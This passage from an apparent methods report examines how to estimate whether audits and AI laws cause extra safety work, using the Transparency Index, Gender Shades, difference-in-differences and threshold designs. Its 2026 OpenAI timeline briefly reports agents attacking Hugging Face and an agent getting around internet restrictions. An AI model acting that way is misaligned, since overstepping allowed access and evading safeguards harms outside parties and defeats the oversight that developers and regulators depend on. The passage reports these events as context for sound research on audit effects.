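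The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running public example of the problem. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 one-point indicators of what they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main model. The index is an audit only in a broad sense, because the researchers see only what companies publish or agree to have published. It measures disclosure rather than safety effort, but few other measures of AI companies have three years of scores.

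| Edition | Developers scored | Who compiled the information | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The researchers | Original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | The developers | Original 100 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 developers, and the researchers for the other 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 |

Transparency scores rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, but much of both changes came from how the researchers produced the scores.

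In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for each company's disclosures. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include information that wasn't yet public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) calculates that information disclosed during this process added 14.2 points to the average score, roughly two thirds of the rise. Without it, the average would have been about 44. The remaining 7 points include anything companies had published since 2023, anything the earlier search had missed, and the effect of scoring different companies.

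The 2025 edition changed more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made several indicators stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for an incomplete description of what its model can do, but the new indicator requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically trained for. Half as many companies submitted reports as in 2024. The seven that did averaged 54 points, while the six whose information the researchers compiled averaged 25. Some of that gap is due to information that only the companies could supply, and some is probably because secretive companies are less likely to submit a report.

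The choice of companies matters even more for the fall in 2025. The five developers that left the index after 2024 had averaged 63 points that year, and the four that replaced them averaged 22 in 2025. The average for the nine developers in both editions fell from 55 to 49. The change of companies therefore accounts for about 11 points of the 17-point fall, before any adjustment for the new indicators.

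### Did the index make companies more transparent?

Bommasani and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the index, together with other interventions, was driving improvement, but they also called it notoriously difficult to establish why companies change their behaviour. Comparing scores for the six companies that the index covered in all three years is a fairer test than comparing the headline averages.

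| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |

All six scores rose in 2024 and fell in 2025. Their average was still 7 points higher in 2025 than in 2023, but AI21 Labs accounts for nearly all of that increase. The average for the other five was 38.0 in 2023, 49.6 in 2024 and 38.4 in 2025. These figures don't support a lasting improvement across the group, although the stricter indicators may hide one.

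Regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern, because the two lowest scorers in 2023 gained the most and the two highest lost the most by 2025. But it only moves extreme scores towards the average, so it can't explain why Meta and OpenAI fell from the top of the group to the bottom, or why AI21 Labs rose from well below the average to well above it.

Researchers also cannot fit the interrupted time series model to these scores, because three yearly scores are too few to estimate four coefficients and none of them dates from before the index existed. Bommasani and colleagues thought that transparency had been declining for several years. If so, the companies' scores would have kept falling without the index, and the simple difference understates its effect. Without earlier scores, researchers cannot measure that decline.

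Companies also had other reasons to disclose or withhold information. Some developers told the researchers that they took part in 2024 because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as a reason for companies to keep quiet about their training data. Companies might have disclosed even less without the index, so the fall in 2025 doesn't prove that it had stopped working.

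Some of the fall was certainly real, because two companies stopped disclosing information that the researchers still asked for. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company did so in 2025. Nine indicators stayed the same in all three editions, and averaging only those nine would give a narrow but much cleaner comparison.

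The best evidence that the index had an effect comes from within a single edition. In the summer of 2025 the researchers sent each company its initial scores and invited a response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by 9.7 points before publication. This is also a before-and-after comparison, but it covers the same companies and indicators over only weeks, so there was little time for anything else to change the scores. The exchange with the researchers almost certainly caused most of the increase. It is less clear how much of the increase came from new disclosure, because some companies may only have pointed out information that the researchers had overlooked.

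The 2024 reports support a similar conclusion. The index led companies to disclose new information because the researchers asked for it, but the evidence that publishing scores had an effect is weaker. If bad publicity in 2023 had pushed companies to improve, those scored that year should have scored well above newcomers in 2024, but they averaged only about a point more.

Even a real rise in these scores may not involve any safety work. AI21 Labs gained 50 points between 2023 and 2024 for the same model, so the gain came from better disclosure. OpenAI gained one point, and the only new information it supplied was an explanation that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated content because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

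### Competing causes at OpenAI, July to November 2026

The remaining threat to a before-and-after comparison is that something else happens at the same time as the audit. OpenAI in the second half of 2026 is an extreme case. If the company's safety work turns out to have risen sharply between June and December, events on at least eleven dates could help to explain the rise.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Why it might increase safety work |
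|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Exposes weak controls on testing |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack, and the METR and Redwood pilot begins | Publicity, and new findings from outsiders |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks | Frees staff to work on safeguards |
| 3 September | OpenAI starts to release Astra, its first model rated "critical" for cyber risk | The company's own rules call for stronger safeguards |
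| 9 September | OpenAI backs federal safety rules and four California bills | Preparation for new laws |
| 12 September | Altman promises employee-level access for evaluators | Preparation for outside scrutiny |
| 20–25 September | An agent gets around internet restrictions, and OpenAI pauses more training | A new weakness to repair |
| 29 September | OpenAI signs the White House accord | A public promise of internal controls and outside assessment |
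| October | California serves OpenAI with a subpoena | Risk of legal penalties |
| 22 October | METR and Redwood publish a summary of their pilot | Publicity about specific flaws |
| 16 November | California sues, and OpenAI announces four outside assessments | Legal risk, and preparation for the assessors |

OpenAI described the August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Press Trust of India reported the September one in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, endorses the bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. The list is incomplete. Illinois also enacted its audit law in July, and at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press in *California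 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI's explanations don't identify a single cause. After the attack, it said it was responding with tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and significantly more investment in stopping misbehaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In November it credited the White House accord but, as thezvi noted, didn't mention Altman's earlier promise, which was a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. The lawsuit can't have prompted the agreements that OpenAI announced the same day, because they had already been negotiated, but the October subpoena could have influenced them.

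The attack ended eight days before the METR and Redwood pilot began, so in monthly data both changes start in the same month. The model can estimate only their combined effect, and better statistics wouldn't change that. If safety work rises by 30 staff-months a month after July, the data fit equally well whether the attack added all 30 and the pilot none, the attack added 10 and the pilot 20, or the attack added 40 and the pilot reduced the total by 10. Weekly data might not separate the effects either, because hiring takes months. Developers could have recruited people who join in October in response to the attack, the pilot or Altman's promise.

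Some of the events also caused others. California's case centres on the Hugging Face attack, and METR would not have spent six days investigating if the attack hadn't happened. The training pauses are even harder to classify, because they free staff for safety work but are also safety measures themselves. A researcher who treats the pauses as a separate cause will remove part of the attack's effect from the estimate.

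Sometimes there is no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose managers approve 30 staff-months of monitoring work because the attack alarmed them and the auditors told them what to repair, and they would have approved none of it if either had been missing. The additionality of the attack and of the audit is then 30 staff-months each, even though the total increase is only 30.

OpenAI might also have taken some of these steps without outside pressure. ITPro reported that the company had decided not to release its next Astra model because of safety concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigns over the company's non-profit control, quotes court testimony that OpenAI's safety committee had formally requested a delay twice before. The decision on Astra may therefore not have been a reaction to the events of the summer, although it looks like one. The group says it lacks details of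 when and why the committee made its requests, so outsiders can't work out how often OpenAI held back models before the attack.

With monthly records from 2025 onwards, a researcher could still estimate the combined effect of everything that happened after July. If the earlier trend pointed to 90 staff-months of safety work in December and the actual figure was 120, the events together would account for about 30. That estimate would help show whether OpenAI responded to the crisis at all, but it would be of little use to a legislator deciding whether to require audits, because the audits could have caused anywhere from none to all of the increase.

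## What does a comparison with unaudited developers add?

A new law or a better tool can change safety work across the whole industry, which complicates a before-and-after comparison. Researchers can adjust for this by subtracting the change at unaudited developers from the change at audited ones. Economists call the result a difference-in-differences estimate. It removes the effects of causes that affect both groups equally, but still includes the effects of causes that affect only the audited developers.

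### Deriving the estimate

Suppose audited developers average 100 safety staff before their audits and 140 afterwards, while unaudited developers go from an average of 60 to 85 over the same period. The average rose by 40 at audited developers and by 25 at unaudited ones, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the audits' effect is 15 additional safety staff per developer.

To see what this assumes, let A₁ and A₂ be the average effort of the audited group before and after, and U₁ and U₂ the same averages for the unaudited group. Write A₂(0) for the audited group's counterfactual effort in the later period, so that the effect is A₂ − A₂(0). The parallel trends assumption is that without audits both groups would have changed by the same amount:

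A₂(0) − A₁ = U₂ − U₁

This gives A₂(0) = A₁ + (U₂ − U₁), which is 125 in the example. Substituting it into the effect gives

Additionality = (A₂ − A₁) − (U₂ − U₁)

The two groups can start at very different levels, because only the changes have to match. As Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain, the derivation also relies on two less visible assumptions. The coming audit must not have changed A₁ (no anticipation), and the audits must not have changed U₂ (no spillover, meaning no effect on developers that were not audited). If these assumptions fail, the estimate becomes

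Estimate = true effect + d − a − s

Here d is how much more the audited group's effort would have grown than the unaudited group's without audits, a is the effort the audited group added early because it expected an audit, and s is the effort that the audits prompted at unaudited developers. If d is 10 people, a is 4, s is 3 and the estimate is 15, the true effect is 12.

As with a single developer's trend, the answer can depend on whether researchers assume growth in people or in percentages. In the example, the unaudited group grew by 25 people, or about 42%. If the audited group would have grown by the same percentage without audits, it would have reached about 142 people, and the audits would appear to have reduced safety staff by 2. Roth and colleagues warn that trends parallel in absolute numbers will usually not be parallel in percentages, and that it is often unclear which to expect.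 AI developers differ so much in size that this choice could affect whether an audit seems to have helped.

### Which competing causes remain

Suppose researchers compared OpenAI in late 2026 with another company that had signed the White House Accord but had no auditors. If the accord raised safety work by the same amount at both companies, the comparison would remove its effect. It would also remove the effect of any new research tool that both companies adopted. The estimate would still include the effects of California's subpoena and lawsuit, because the state targeted only OpenAI. It would also include most of the effect of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI had more to repair than its competitors did.

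A developer may invite auditors because it is already expanding its safety team, which makes d positive and the estimate too high. Compulsory audits on a fixed schedule avoid this problem, but if the law covers every large developer, no large developer is left unaudited for comparison.

Regression to the mean can also mislead researchers who choose a comparison company because its recent safety effort looks similar. Suppose the audited developer usually does 200 staff-months of safety work a quarter, and an unaudited developer usually does 150 but happened to do 200 in the quarter before the audit. In the next quarter, the unaudited developer returns to 150 and the audited one stays at 200, so the comparison shows a false gain of 50 staff-months.

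Unaudited developers are also becoming scarce, since METR alone assessed four leading developers in early 2026. Using developers that were audited earlier as the comparison group fails if an audit's effect builds up over time. Suppose each audit leads a developer to hire 10 extra people every half-year afterwards, and one developer is audited in January and another in July. Both hire 10 extra people in the second half of the year, so the comparison gives an effect of zero for the July audit, although the true effect is 10. Roth and colleagues describe methods that avoid this by comparing only against groups that have not yet had the treatment.

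### The Gender Shades follow-up

One study has directly compared audited and unaudited AI companies, although the products were face-analysis software. The audit, known as Gender Shades, took place in May 2017. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Stanford, tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. Each product judged whether a photo showed a man or a woman. The test set had more than 1,200 photos of members of parliaments, with a much larger share of women and dark-skinned people than the usual test sets. All three products had their highest error rates for darker-skinned women.

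The auditors sent the companies their paper, with company names left out, on 19 December 2017. The results became public, with names, in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Product | In the 2017 audit | May 2017 | August 2018 | Change in percentage points |
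|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | Unknown |

All three audited companies released new versions between the tests, and their error rates across all the photos fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. In 2018 both unaudited products had higher error rates for darker-skinned women than any of the audited ones.

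Error rates are results, so they don't show how much work the companies did.

### The missing baseline

A difference-in-differences estimate needs four averages, but the follow-up has only three. It has no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so we can't tell how much their products changed. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that "no conclusions can be made about the rate of non-target product improvements" (the targets are the three companies in the first audit). Yet they also conclude that the audit was "much more effective in reducing disparities in target products than non-targeted systems", which they can't know without that rate. The 2018 figures alone would look the same if Amazon's product had always been worse than Microsoft's and the audit had changed nothing.

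A simple calculation, which is not part of the study, helps to judge how plausible that is. Suppose the audit had no effect and Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women fell by as much as the audited companies' rates did, between 17.7 and 30.4 points. Amazon's rate in 2017 would then have been between 49% and 62%. Random guessing gives 50%, so Amazon would have been selling a product that was about as bad as guessing for these women, or worse. The same calculation for Kairos gives 40% to 53%.

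Amazon therefore probably did not improve as much as the audited companies. The evidence is weaker for Kairos, because a 40% error rate would have been only about 5 points worse than the rates of IBM and Face++ in 2017. Rates near 50% also occurred. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* reports that two of the audited products had error rates above 46% for women in the darkest of six skin-tone categories.

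The same approach gives a lower limit for the estimate under different assumptions about 2017. The average fall at the three audited companies was 22.5 points.

| Assumption about Amazon and Kairos in 2017 | Largest possible average fall at the two | Smallest possible estimate of the audit's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither was worse than guessing (50%) | 23.1 | −0.6 |
| Neither was worse than the worst audited product (34.7%) | 7.8 | 14.7 |
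| Neither improved between 2017 and 2018 | 0 | 22.5 |

The weakest assumption allows an estimate of about zero, but only if both products were guessing at random for darker-skinned women in 2017, which is hard to believe. The second assumption is more plausible and leaves a large estimate. All three rows still depend on parallel trends. If the audited companies were investing more in face analysis than Amazon and Kairos, their products would have improved faster even without an audit, and no figure from 2017 alone could correct for that.

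Another possible comparison group in the study is the lighter-skinned men in the same set of photos. A researcher could subtract the improvement for these men from the improvement for darker-skinned women at the same company, to remove the effect of anything that improved the whole product. But none of the audited products had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men in 2017, so that rate could hardly fall. The subtraction would therefore barely change the estimate, whatever had caused the improvement.

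### Planned work and IBM's own test

IBM released its new version 66 days after the auditors sent the paper, while Microsoft took 189 days and Face++ 190. IBM may have been faster because it took the audit more seriously, or because it had finished most of the work before the results arrived.

In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that IBM had been working on the new model for "roughly eight to nine months" and that it wasn't specifically a response to the paper. If so, the work began around May or June 2017, about six months before IBM learned of the findings. Puri also said IBM had used half a million images and a different neural network, which would be a lot to put together in 66 days.

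Puri's account is a self-report, but it is credible enough that IBM's improvement should not count as induced work without supporting internal records. The audit might still have brought the release forward, since it came on 23 February, 66 days after the notice and one day before Buolamwini presented the results at a conference. IBM's project records would show whether managers had moved the date.

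If IBM's fall of 17.7 points was entirely planned, a large company could improve that much in 15 months for its own reasons. Measured against that baseline, Microsoft's additional improvement was less than 2 points and that of Face++ was about 13. Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when it announced its improvements in June 2018, according to Fortune (2018). This suggests that the audit influenced the update, but doesn't show what Microsoft would have done otherwise.

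IBM also ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women. The auditors measured 16.97% that August. IBM counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted whichever answer the software rated more likely. Suppose a product gets 17 of 100 photos wrong, but is more than 99% confident about only 60 of the photos and wrong on 2 of those. Its error rate is 17% under the auditors' rule and 3.3% under IBM's.

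IBM's rule suits a customer who ignores uncertain answers, though that customer would get no usable answer for 40 of those photos. The problem is that the rule changed between the two measurements. IBM described the update as a nearly tenfold cut in errors, which matches the fall from the auditors' 34.7% to its own 3.46%, but under the auditors' rule the error rate only halved. IBM had also rebuilt the test set because the auditors had not shared theirs, so differences between the photos may explain part of the gap.

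The auditors left out any photo in which the software found no face, so a product's score could improve if it failed to detect faces it would have misjudged.

IBM's ability to rebuild the test raises a further doubt, because a company that knows what the test looks like can train its product to do well on similar photos. Raji and Buolamwini accept that the products may have improved more on photos of parliamentarians than on other faces, and suggest using a separate test set. Improvements in judging gender may also not carry over to other uses, such as checking whether two photos show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, many of them for this purpose, and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

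### Spillover to Kairos

Kairos was a poor choice of unaudited company in one respect, because it had paid close attention to the Gender Shades audit. Its chief executive responded publicly to the audit and published an article about bias in face recognition. Raji and Buolamwini chose the company for the follow-up because of this engagement. If the audit led Kairos to improve its product, the comparison group's results include part of the audit's effect.

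Suppose Kairos's error rate fell by 12 points because its staff had read the audit, and Amazon's didn't change. The average fall at the two unaudited companies would be 6 points, and a difference-in-differences estimate would subtract those 6 points from the fall at the audited companies. The estimate would be too low, even though the audit had helped more companies than those named in it.

Spillover also makes it harder to define the effect on the audited companies. Gender Shades named several competitors at once partly so that each would feel pressure when another responded. Face++ released its new version one day after Microsoft, which could be a coincidence or a sign of that pressure. If this pressure mattered, auditing Microsoft alone would have had a different effect on Microsoft, and the average effect across the three companies would be a poor estimate of the effect of auditing one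 company alone.

At AI developers, spillover could also make estimates too high. Safety specialists are scarce, so a developer that expands its safety team after an audit may recruit from its competitors. If it hires 10 people from an unaudited developer's safety team, its own team grows by 10 and the other shrinks by 10, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 20 even though the industry has gained no safety staff. Researchers can check for this by recording where new staff come from and reporting the change at unaudited developers separately, instead of only subtracting it from the change at audited developers.

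Using comparison developers that know little about the audit reduces spillover, but they tend to be less similar to the audited ones. A small developer in another country may never have heard of a confidential review at OpenAI, but it also has different customers, laws and growth. A close competitor would probably share OpenAI's trends, but its staff read the same reports, so the audit could affect its safety work too.

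### Inference with few companies

Even with complete data, a comparison of five companies can't provide strong statistical evidence. Standard methods average over many independent cases so that unusual events at single companies cancel out. With three audited companies and two unaudited ones, a single reorganisation or product launch can determine the result. Testing each product on more photos measures its error rate more precisely but doesn't solve this problem.

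In a permutation test, researchers calculate the difference between audited and unaudited companies, then recalculate it for every other way of choosing which companies had the audit. If the audit had no effect on any company, and every choice was equally likely, the real difference should not stand out. The p-value is the share of all choices that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

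With three of five companies audited, there are only 10 possible choices:

5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

The actual choice of audited products is always one of the 10 possible choices, so the p-value can't be below 0.10, however large the effect. The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05. In August 2018 the three audited products had the three lowest error rates for darker-skinned women, which is the most extreme result possible and has a p-value of 0.10. The test also compares only error rates in 2018, so it doesn't measure improvement.

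Adding a few companies can considerably lower the minimum p-value. With three of six companies audited, there are 20 possible choices of which to audit and the minimum is 0.05. With four of nine, there are 126 choices and the minimum is about 0.008. If only one company is audited, it takes 20 companies in total to reach 0.05. These figures hold only if every choice was equally likely, as in a lottery. Gender Shades instead chose companies partly for their market share, and Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software.

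Other methods replace the lottery with assumptions about the companies. Researchers can assume that unusual events follow a bell curve with the same spread at every company. With five companies, an estimate must then be about 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of about 2. Another method uses many untreated groups to estimate how much such events vary, which works for American states but not for an industry with a handful of leading developers. Roth and colleagues conclude that every available method for small numbers of groups needs some potentially strong assumption.

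Another approach may work better for studying AI developers. Researchers can treat the companies as the only cases of interest, count any unusual event at one of them as a violation of parallel trends, and estimate how large a violation would overturn the result.

### Bounding violations of parallel trends

The usual check on parallel trends is whether the two groups moved together before the audits. This is worth doing, but it can't prove the assumption, because the groups could have diverged later even without the audits. Roth and colleagues repeat an example in which the average heights of boys and girls rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Someone who relied on the earlier parallel trend could wrongly conclude that bar mitzvahs, which Jewish boys have at 13, make boys taller.

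The check can also miss a difference in trends that existed before the audits. Suppose audits have no effect, but safety work was always growing slightly faster at audited developers than at unaudited ones. If researchers measure the periods before and after the audits equally precisely, a difference in trends that the check would catch half the time will also produce a statistically significant false effect half the time. Studies that pass the check can even be more biased than average, because they include those in which random variation masked the difference.

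Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail check with a range. They assume that the difference in trends after the treatment is at most M times the largest difference seen between consecutive periods before it. The researcher chooses M and reports how the conclusion changes with it.

In the earlier staffing example, the gap between the audited and unaudited groups grew from 40 people to 55, which gave an estimate of 15. Suppose the gap at the four half-yearly counts up to the audits had been 35, 37, 36 and 40, so that it changed by +2, −1 and +4. With M = 1, the trends could have differed by up to the largest of these changes, 4 people, in the half-year after the audits, and the effect lies between 11 and 19. With M = 2, it lies between 7 and 23. The range includes zero only when M reaches 3.75, so the audits could have had no effect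 only if the gap would have grown by 15 without them, nearly four times the largest earlier change. The range widens over time because the trends can diverge further in each period. A year after the audits, M = 1 allows a bias of up to 8 people in either direction.

Rambachan and Roth also offer a version for trends that change gradually. It extends the latest difference in trends and limits how much that difference can change in the next period. The gap grew by 4 people in the last half-year before the audits, so extending that growth lowers the estimate from 15 to 11. Growth in the gap had changed by up to 5 people from one half-year to the next, and allowing for a similar change gives a range of 6 to 16.

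These ranges ignore measurement error, which would make them wider. The method needs figures for both groups from at least two periods before the audits, and preferably many more. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog explains that a longer history gives differences in trends more time to emerge, so finding none is more reassuring. The method doesn't work for Gender Shades because the audited products have only one earlier measurement and the unaudited ones have none.

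Choosing M requires knowledge of the companies. If an audit happened during a quiet period, M = 1 may be larger than necessary. Even M = 2 might be too small for OpenAI in the second half of 2026, because nothing in its earlier history resembled the Hugging Face attack.

Developers may also change their behavior before an audit because they expect it. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* assumes that the treatment had no effect before it began, so any earlier difference must come from different trends. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out that an earlier difference can come from both anticipation and different trends. In the example, the jump of 4 people just before the audits might be early hiring by developers that knew auditors were coming. The researcher then has to set a limit on the effect of anticipation as well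 as on the difference in trends.

When several developers have audits at different times, some comparisons will be more credible than others. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) proposes dropping the groups for which parallel trends is implausible and reporting the effect only for the rest. A study of AI audits might keep developers whose audits followed a fixed schedule and drop those whose audits followed an incident. The paper warns that choosing groups by their earlier trends brings back the bias of the pass-or-fail check, unless the statistical method accounts for the selection. Researchers can avoid this bias by deciding which audits to include before they see the staffing data.

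### Synthetic control

Researchers can also look for a better comparison by using the synthetic control method, which Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller developed. It compares the audited company with a weighted average of unaudited ones. The researcher chooses non-negative weights that add up to one and make the average follow the audited company as closely as possible before the audit. The same weighted average afterwards is an estimate of what the company would have done without the audit.

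| Developer | Safety staff at four half-yearly counts up to the audit | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | 70, 80, 90, 100 | 140 |
| Small unaudited | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 82 |
| Large unaudited | 160, 170, 180, 190 | 230 |

In this invented case, a weighted average of the two unaudited developers, with three quarters of the weight on the small one and one quarter on the large one, matches the audited developer exactly at all four counts. Six months after the audit, the weighted average is 119 people and the audited developer has 140, so the estimated effect is 21 people. A simple difference-in-differences estimate gives the two unaudited developers equal weight. They grew by 26 people on average and the audited developer grew by 40, so that estimate is 14.

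Past growth can't show which answer is right, because all three developers had grown by 10 people every half-year. For the same reason, Rambachan and Roth's bounds don't help. They multiply the largest past difference by M, and that difference is zero, so they give an effect of exactly 14 people for any M. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) identifies this weakness and instead considers every weighted average of unaudited developers whose earlier trend matches that of the audited group. Here every weighted average of the two unaudited developers qualifies, so the counterfactual growth could be anywhere from 12 to 40 people, and the audit's effect anywhere from zero to 28.

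Synthetic control needs a long series of figures from before the audit, because a match over a few periods can happen by chance. It also needs several unaudited developers that the audit didn't affect. A weighted average of these developers can't exceed the largest of them, so the method can't match the staffing level of a developer that is bigger than all the others. That would be a problem for studying the companies that auditors visit most. Researchers could instead match safety staff as a share of all staff, but they would then estimate the audit's effect on that share, not on the amount of work.

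## Can the reach and timing of a law reveal what it changed?

When a law requires safety work, legislators decide which companies must act and by when, so estimates of the law's effect depend less on which developers chose to be audited. Researchers in other fields estimate such effects by comparing companies just above and just below a size threshold, or places where similar laws took effect in different years. These methods are hard to apply to AI laws because each law covers only a few companies, and different laws cover mostly the same ones.

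### Dates, thresholds and duties

The European Union and three American states regulate developers of the most capable models. The table is based on a summary that METR updated in July 2026. Its thresholds and duties for California and Illinois match the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. "Operations" are the individual calculations that computers perform during training.

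| Rules | Companies covered | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions | Risk assessment, a safety framework and model reports for the EU's AI Office, outside evaluators | Compliance expected from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
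| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but with a more detailed framework and incident reports within 72 hours | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus registration, incident reports within 72 hours and an annual independent audit | Registration from 1 January 2027, framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

The EU code is a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it, while Meta declined and must show compliance by other means. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she later signed amendments that bring the act closer to California's law.

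Developers below $500 million in revenue still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, so researchers who compare developers on either side of that threshold are comparing light duties with heavy ones. The Illinois audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The act sets no deadline within the year, so some first reports may not appear until late 2028.

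The EU code already contains something close to an audit duty. According to METR, signatories should engage independent outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similar to or safer than an earlier one, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

### Regression discontinuity

A company with revenue of $510 million has all the duties of a large developer under the state laws, and one with $490 million doesn't, although the two are probably much alike. A regression discontinuity design uses this fact. Researchers fit one line to the safety work of companies above the threshold and another to companies below it, and compare what the two lines predict at exactly $500 million:

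Effect = prediction from above − prediction from below

If safety work jumps at the threshold and nothing else changes there, the law probably caused the jump.

The method requires many companies close to the threshold. Perhaps five to eight frontier developers have revenue above $500 million, and most are far above it. The laws also count the revenue of affiliated companies, so Google DeepMind qualifies through its parent Alphabet, whose revenue is more than $100 billion a year. Comparing Alphabet with a start-up that earns $200 million is a poor way to estimate the effect of crossing $500 million.

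The estimate would be imprecise, as an invented example shows. Suppose researchers score developers' safety practices from 0 to 100. Eight developers are above the revenue threshold, with revenues doubling from $1 billion up to $128 billion, and four are below it, with revenues halving from $250 million down to about $31 million. On each side, scores change by a fixed amount each time revenue doubles, apart from random scatter with a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% margin of error for the jump in scores at the threshold is then about ±33 points, or ±41 with only the five smallest developers above the threshold. Researchers could miss the effect of a law that raised scores by 30 points, and even these margins assume that the same pattern holds from $1 billion to the largest company.

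The computing-power threshold may eventually be more useful. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But 30 models from six companies would still be evidence about only six safety programmes. The threshold may also change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions.

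The AI Office can exempt a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations or decide that the rules cover one below it, so crossing the threshold changes only the probability of coverage. Researchers have to adjust for this by dividing the jump in the average safety score at the threshold by the jump in the share of developers covered. If the share rises from 20% to 80% and the score rises by 6 points, the estimated effect of coverage is 6 ÷ 0.6, or 10 points.

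### Staying below a threshold

Regression discontinuity also assumes that companies can't choose which side of the threshold they are on. A developer with revenue near $500 million could try to stay below the threshold by delaying a contract from December to January, because the state laws' threshold applies to revenue in the preceding calendar year. Moving the AI business into a subsidiary wouldn't help, since affiliates' revenue counts.

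A developer could also limit the computing power it uses for training. The California and Illinois definitions include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid them by splitting one model's training into stages. But neither definition mentions the computing power used to train a larger model whose answers then serve as training data. A developer might therefore produce a fairly capable model that stays below 10²⁶ operations.

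The leading developers are unlikely to give up revenue or training to avoid writing a framework. Smaller companies near the threshold have more reason to, and regression discontinuity relies on comparing those companies. Suppose a law has no effect on safety work, and the five developers on each side of the threshold would average 50 points on a safety score. Of the five above it, two score 20 and three score 70. If the two low scorers keep their revenue below the threshold to avoid the law, the average above it rises to 70 and the average below it falls to about 41. Researchers would find a 29-point jump even though no developer had changed its safety practices.

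An unusually large number of companies just below a threshold is a warning sign that some are holding back to avoid the law, but detecting such a cluster takes dozens of companies. Holding back can also be a real effect of the law. A developer that trains a smaller model to escape the rules may have reduced the risk from its products, even though its safety staff did nothing new.

### Staggered start dates

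When similar laws start at different times in different places, researchers can compare places where the law already applies with places where it doesn't yet. California's law took effect a year before New York's and two years before the Illinois audits, so the three states seem to allow this comparison.

The problem is that the laws regulate the same companies, and those companies can't easily behave differently in each state. Crowell & Moring notes that the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users there, wherever the developer is based. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* explains that New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so a company could in principle avoid the law by keeping a model out of New York. But a developer normally tests a model once,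 with one safety team, before releasing it everywhere, so the same safety work covers both California and New York.

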